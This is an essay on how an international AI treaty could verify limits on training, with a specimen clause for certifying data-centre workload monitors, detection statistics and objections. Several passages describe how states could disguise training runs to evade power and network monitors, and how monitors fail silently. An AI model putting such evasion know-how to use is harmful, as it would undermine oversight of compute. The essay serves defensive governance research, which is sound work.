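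The United States and China matter far more than other states, and neither will easily agree to be outvoted. Both also have trade and military secrets in their data centres. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that every gain in assurance may expose something valuable, and that limiting exposure always leaves some doubt. His example is from early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspectors.

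| Device | What carries over to AI | What does not | What must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to examine new methods | Easy to agree on | No budget, test or deadline | Pay for research and require a decision |
| Technical body | Joint trials, with each side free to take equipment apart | Consensus, which held up a digital camera for nine years | Decide by majority on a published test |
| Simplified change | Technical updates without ratification | The 20 months that the Novichok change took | Decide in weeks, but only on technical details |
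| Review conference | A say for smaller states | Five-year intervals and package deals | Hold technical reviews every year, with separate decisions |
| Approval trigger | States accept the duty before the tool exists | A body that never has to decide | Set a default for when it does not |
| Dated start | Companies have a reason to invest early | A date that only an unfinished tool can meet | Offer a second way to comply that works already |
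| Interim rule | Inspectors on site | Occasional visits, because training can finish between them | Allow access at any time |
| Stored evidence | Later methods can expose earlier violations | Penalties that come after a model has spread | Combine it with checks that work now |

Most of the changes concern how quickly devices are approved. A camera that takes nine years to approve would be old but usable, while an AI monitor could be useless because the chips it was designed for would be gone. Protecting secrets is a reason for slower approval, since a government that must decide within weeks has less time to find out what a monitor reveals. Long trials followed by a short voting period would meet both concerns.

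### Who would inspect

In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre brought together about 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students to study its database of agreements. The database covers 99 verification mechanisms that states agreed on between 1959 and 2015.

The number of parties to an agreement strongly predicts who inspects. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, found that the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, but in only 53 per cent of multilateral cases. In another 26 per cent of multilateral cases, a body that the treaty had created carried out the inspections, and in 21 per cent an existing outside body did.

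Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors do. The institutions tend to have access to wide areas, while the parties' inspectors examine particular items in depth. The institutions also carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms.

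*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, gives each of 31 agreements a score out of 100 for how thorough its checks are, based on features such as depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. Bilateral treaties had the most thorough checks. The 1991 START treaty scored 58.69, while the multilateral Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82. The researchers think politics explains the outliers better than the danger of the weapons does, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks of each other.

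These scores measure what states wrote into their treaties, not whether the treaties caught violators, and they depend on weights that the researchers chose. Still, they suggest that the number of parties will shape an AI treaty's inspections. The United States and China would probably want to send their own people into each other's data centres. A treaty with 60 parties would need a secretariat, because 60 states cannot all inspect one another.

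The Uppsala groups give different advice. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories by governments and prepare a multilateral inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation with a global monitoring network, in which unusual readings would trigger inspections automatically. They argue that states often fail to request a challenge inspection when a great power protects the suspect. A treaty could combine the two approaches by having American and Chinese experts attack each monitor before an international staff operates it.

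### A specimen clause

Suppose the United States, China and other states conclude a treaty that enters into force on 1 January 2028. It bans training runs above a set size but lets companies keep using existing models. Each party has declared its large data centres. The treaty's clause on future tools might read:

An AI treaty could use workload monitors, which are equipment outside the chips that checks whether a data centre is doing only the work its operator has declared. A monitor could measure electric current, power use, and the volume and timing of network traffic, but could not copy models, training data or users' messages. The parties would spend at least $200 million a year on joint research into monitors, each paying in proportion to the AI chips it has declared. Two teams, one chosen by the United States and one by China, would receive each monitor's full design and have six months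 to defeat it. To pass, a monitor would have to detect at least 90 per cent of the training runs hidden by each method the teams find, and raise a false alarm on no more than 1 per cent of days, both at 95 per cent confidence. It would fail if either team could tamper with it unnoticed or extract protected secrets from its records. It would retake the test every year, and before use with any new type of chip. The treaty's secretariat would run the test and publish the result, which would stand unless a certification board rejected it within 90 days by five votes out of seven. The United States and China would each name two board members, and the other parties would elect three. From 1 January 2031, every declared data centre would have to use a certified monitor or slow the connections between groups of 128 chips to a speed set in an annex. Until a certified monitor was working at a site,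 inspectors could enter at any time, count chips, install cameras and rerun declared jobs. They could do the same after an alarm at a monitored site, without a request from any party. Operators would keep sealed records of power use and network activity for ten years under joint custody, and inspectors could apply any certified method to them. If the secretariat could reproduce a way to defeat a certified monitor or extract secrets from it, it would suspend that model until a repaired version passed the test. Affected sites would return to the inspections used before monitoring at once and slow their connections within seven days.

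### The money and the kind of tool

Paragraph 1 turns a vague duty to cooperate into an obligation to pay. Baker and colleagues recommend research funding, pilot programmes and attempts by outsiders to break each tool, for example in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency. Good staff would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers on leading AI systems at $500,000 to $3 million. Half the specimen budget would pay for only 200 engineers at $500,000 each, so the parties would probably also have to borrow staff from AI companies.

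The definition in paragraph 2 covers sensors that nobody has invented yet, but it excludes access to the models. It also requires the equipment to be outside the chips. Engineers could add such monitors to existing data centres, and researchers have built early versions.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of activity, then trained software to tell AI training from everyday AI use and from non-AI work. The software was right 97 per cent of the time on models that were not in its training data.

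In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) trained software to recognize only the declared work and raise an alarm at anything else. He hid 188 short bursts of training among declared work, and the software detected all of them, half within three seconds. This method suits a treaty better than one that requires predicting what a violation will look like. But the trial used one chip and a very small model, and Kimpson did not adapt the hidden training to evade the software.

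Recognising the type of work a site is doing also does not show how much hidden work it could do. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power meter could miss on an Nvidia A100 chip. In the worst case, it could miss 1.16 times the chip's normal capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. Under the strictest extra conditions, which include letting the verifier rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 0.059.

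Even 5.9 per cent of capacity may be too much, since it equals 590 chips in a data centre with 10,000 H100s. The MIRI draft's upper training limit is about what 16 H100s could do in two years, and 590 could do it in about 20 days. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from an older chip and give an upper bound, not a demonstrated method of cheating. It still suggests that power readings need support from network readings and reruns, both of which the clause allows.

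Secrets may be easier to protect than the sensors' sensitivity suggests. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but keeping only one in 256 barely affected the results. A treaty could therefore limit how finely a monitor records, as Open Skies limits the sharpness of photographs. The secrecy trial in paragraph 3 would have to establish whether the coarser readings still reveal anything valuable.

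### What 29 clean trials show

Suppose a monitor's true detection rate is exactly 90 per cent, and the Secretariat hides 29 training runs for it to find. The chance that it finds them all is:

> 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

If a monitor succeeds in all 29 trials, the result supports a detection rate of at least 90 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, because a monitor with a lower rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so. With 28 trials, a monitor with a 90 per cent rate would have a 0.052 chance of succeeding in all of them, which is just too high. NASA uses the same standard for methods of finding cracks in critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft, according to *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021).

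Good monitors would often fail such a short test. One that detects 95 per cent of runs would have about a 23 per cent chance of detecting all 29 and passing. The Secretariat could allow one miss in 46 trials or two in 61 and keep the same level of confidence. The same monitor would pass the 61-trial test about 41 per cent of the time.

Repeated attempts make a monitor more likely to pass by chance. A monitor that detects exactly 90 per cent of runs has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing each 29-trial test, but about a 38 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. The Secretariat should publish every attempt and require developers to explain what they changed after a failure.

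The test must also limit false alarms, because a monitor that flagged everything as a violation would also catch every real one. To support a claim that the false-alarm rate is no more than 1 per cent, the Secretariat needs 299 days of compliant work without an alarm, which ten data centres could provide in a month.

Kimpson's software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre had its own sensor and each sensor raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 27,000 a day. A working monitor would have to combine readings from many chips before alerting inspectors.

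All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. Twenty-nine runs of the same program on the same afternoon would be closer to one trial than to 29. When Kimpson trained a version of his software on about four minutes of normal work from one day, it wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. The Secretariat would need to vary the sites, days and models across trials.

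### An opponent who chooses how to cheat

Unlike a crack in a spacecraft, a state that breaks a treaty tries to avoid detection. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) therefore models inspection as a game in which the violator plans its violation strategically. Such a violator looks for the method of cheating with the lowest detection rate, so the average rate matters little to it.

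Suppose a monitor catches every run hidden by nine methods but only 43 per cent of those hidden by a tenth. If the Secretariat tests only the first nine, the monitor passes with a perfect score. If the Secretariat picks at random from all ten for each trial, the monitor still has about an 18 per cent chance of passing all 29 trials. A violator who knows about the tenth method would use only that one and would escape detection 57 per cent of the time.

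Similarly, in the laboratory, one classifier's detection rate fell to 43 per cent against a disguise it had not been trained on, according to Kimpson. Gargiulo and Kulp's software caught 48 to 88 per cent of runs under a similar disguise, depending on the model, and at least 98 per cent once they added a rule aimed at that disguise. They concluded that a new evasion method was a bigger challenge than a new AI model.

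Even a hundred more successful detections of undisguised training would reveal almost nothing about whether a device could detect disguised training. The same reasoning applies to inspecting aircraft for cracks. AFGROW's *Basic Considerations in Quantifying NDI Capability* explains that one way to prove an inspection method is to test it on cracks of a single size, but the result then applies only to cracks of that size. AFGROW notes elsewhere that adding many very large cracks to a test does not make the estimate more precise.

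For this reason, paragraph 3 requires the monitor to detect every trial of each attack method. If the attack teams find ten methods, the monitor faces 290 trials, 29 for each method. A monitor that detects any one method 90 per cent of the time or less has at most a 4.7 per cent chance of passing, however well it detects the other nine.

The teams cannot quantify the risk from cheating methods that nobody thought of, but they can provide evidence that skilled people with the full design and a strong motive spent six months looking for a flaw and found none. This evidence is more convincing if the teams work for the states that would otherwise be suspicious. China's team would want to find any flaw that could help the United States cheat, and the American team would look for flaws that could help China. Either team might hide a flaw so that its own government could use it, but it would risk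 the other team finding and reporting it.

The IAEA already requires a vulnerability assessment before it uses new safeguards equipment. A failure at that stage can waste years of work, so *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010) recommends involving the assessors while engineers are still designing the equipment. This costs more and takes longer at first. The joint research programme could pay for this early assessment, so that someone would have seriously tried to break the monitor before the teams' six months began.

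### The vote, the date and the checks before it

The Board's voting rule is a compromise between a veto and an ordinary majority. The United States and China have two votes each, so neither can confirm or reject a result alone, but either could outvote the other with the support of the three elected members. The MIRI draft avoids this by giving both countries vetoes.

Under paragraph 6, a power that loses the vote can still refuse the monitor and instead slow its connections enough to make large training runs impractical. Slowing connections needs no new technology, so every party can meet the 2031 date even if no monitor has passed. The rule covers both old and new data centres, so no owner can escape it by starting construction early.

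Slow connections would also hinder permitted training runs that need more than 128 chips. A company that wants full speed back therefore has a reason to want a certified monitor, and perhaps to help build one.

Until 2031 the specimen treaty relies on inspectors. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. She rated a public database of news, patents and company announcements as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by companies were the next most feasible. She rated full hardware inventories low in feasibility because no central body has the power to demand them. The treaty would create such a body, which could start with inventories at declared sites while researchers used the public database to look for undeclared sites.

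Better AI may extract more from the sealed records in paragraph 8 than their owners expected, which Daley gives as a reason for states to fear monitoring. The ban on recording models and data limits that risk.

### A party stalls certification

Suppose the attack teams finish testing the monitor on 1 March 2030, and the Secretariat publishes a passing result that day. One great power dislikes the monitor, so its two Board members ask for further trials and then stop attending meetings.

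They cannot prevent a decision. If the other five members agree, they can confirm the result immediately. Otherwise it stands on 30 May because nobody has rejected it. From 2031 the reluctant power must either install the monitor or slow its connections.

A party could do more damage earlier, by paying its research contribution late or failing to name an attack team. The specimen does not address either problem. Drafters could let the Secretariat appoint a team from other countries if a party has not named one within 60 days, and let the other parties cover missing money and recover it later. They would also need a deadline for starting each test, because the 90 days start only once there is a result.

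None of these devices would work if a country stopped cooperating altogether, as Russia did when it suspended its participation in New START. But the country could no longer blame a slow technical process, so the other parties would know that it had chosen not to cooperate.

### A flaw appears after installation

Suppose that in 2032 a researcher finds a way to hide training from a type of monitor used at 100 data centres. Once the Secretariat has reproduced the method, those sites return to full inspections immediately and slow their connections within a week. Because the Secretariat must reproduce the method first, a rival cannot trigger these measures just by making an accusation.

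Inspectors would then search the stored records for signs that anyone had already used the flaw. The records might be inconclusive if the flaw affected the raw readings as well as the software that interprets them.

Someone has to notice the flaw first, and a broken monitor can look normal. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which a monitor constantly raises alarms over honest work, from silent ones, in which it misses training and raises no alarms. In one experiment, he left out some of the declared work when he taught the software but included it when he set the alarm level. The software then missed all 188 hidden bursts.

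Inspectors can often expose a silent failure by running some training openly and checking that the monitor flags it. In this test, the working version of Kimpson's software flagged all of the training, and the broken version flagged 0.17 per cent. The test missed a subtler fault, in which a small amount of training had contaminated the recordings of declared work used to set the alarm level. The software still flagged over 99 per cent of the open training but none of the best-disguised run. Inspectors therefore need to test the monitor with training disguised as a violator would disguise it, and to be present when an operator records its declared work.

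Suspension would be less disruptive if the parties had certified two different monitors and used each at half the sites. The parties could also try new models at a few sites first. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA introduced a new type of seal this way, piloting it before a wider rollout that was meant to eventually replace the old seals.

### Training changes

The hardest case is a new training method that the monitor was not built to measure. Software trained to recognise particular kinds of training might misclassify the new kind as ordinary use. Software that checks only for declared work is more likely to detect it. Kimpson's software was in an alarm state 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI.

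Such an alarm means only that the chips are doing something undeclared. An operator may have made a mistake or installed new software. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions rather than an immediate accusation. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors respond to unfamiliar activity by reviewing the code or updating the software that classifies it.

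An operator could try to declare the new method as something harmless so that the monitor would learn to accept it. The main defence is to rerun declared jobs, because inspectors would then see what the jobs produced.

Suppose, however, that the new method lets companies train a large model on thousands of small groups of chips with slow connections. The choice in paragraph 6 would lose its value, because slow connections would no longer prevent training. If the groups were too small to require declaration, no one would monitor them either. The parties would have to lower the size threshold for declaring sites, which would extend the treaty to new places.

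The Board should not make that change alone. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could make it for 30 days in an emergency. The specimen treaty could include the same power but require the parties to ratify any permanent extension. Separately, the Secretariat could lower the connection speed in Annex C under a short silence procedure. Technical corrections would then stay quick, and legislatures would still decide who must accept inspectors.

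### Objections and replies

Promising better verification tools later can give governments an excuse to start with a weak treaty. Ministers could sign a treaty in 2028 that nobody can verify and announce that monitors are coming in 2031. The specimen text makes this harder by giving inspectors access from the first day, and the parties could set the first limits at a level that inspectors can check without monitors. It cannot make governments accept strict limits. The 1963 test ban treaty openly banned only the tests that states could verify without inspectors, and underground testing continued for decades.

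States may also refuse to consent in advance to intrusion they can't foresee. No government can tell its legislature exactly what equipment will arrive in 2031, and American courts might not enforce a later decision that Congress never approved. The clause partly addresses this by listing what monitors may measure and what they may never copy, so a legislature would approve those limits when it ratified the treaty. A party that still dislikes the result can slow its connections instead.

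Roughly 140 states have accepted a vaguer commitment to allow wide-area sampling if the IAEA's Board approves it. They have not had to honour it, which weakens the precedent. Wan and colleagues expect deep access to AI systems and training data to be much harder to justify than reporting and automatic triggers. The United States and China would probably demand exceptions for military data centres, and each would then worry about the other's exempt sites.

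Some critics think a published test would help violators prepare. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that research on verification could guide violators, but judges its own contribution to that risk to be small. Keeping the details from the public would be sensible, but the most likely violators would still know them, because they are parties to the treaty and their own engineers attacked the monitor. The attack teams receive the design because the test has to assume that a violator knows it.

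Only a few companies can make advanced chips at present, which helps inspectors, but Ansari warns that this advantage could fade before the most ambitious tools are ready. That is a reason to begin with equipment outside the chips. He also argues that the equipment should have to show signs of tampering, as in IAEA verification, rather than be impossible to tamper with. The specimen uses this lower standard, which engineers are more likely to meet by 2031.

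A party can always leave before the date arrives. START let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk (*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026). An AI treaty would almost certainly contain a similar right. Drafters could require inspections to continue during the notice period, so that the other parties would have six months' warning and some idea of what the departing state was doing. A state with a large stock of chips could still train a powerful model soon after it left.

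Finally, the country that leads in AI may not want monitoring. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power. Daley accepts that a country expecting a lasting and decisive advantage has little reason to take part. He thinks monitoring becomes plausible when neither side is sure that a lead will last and both would give something up to avoid being surprised. Treaty wording cannot create that interest in monitoring. If the interest lasts only a year or two, governments would have to sign before the monitors were finished, and the treaty would need a clause committing them to adopt the monitors later.
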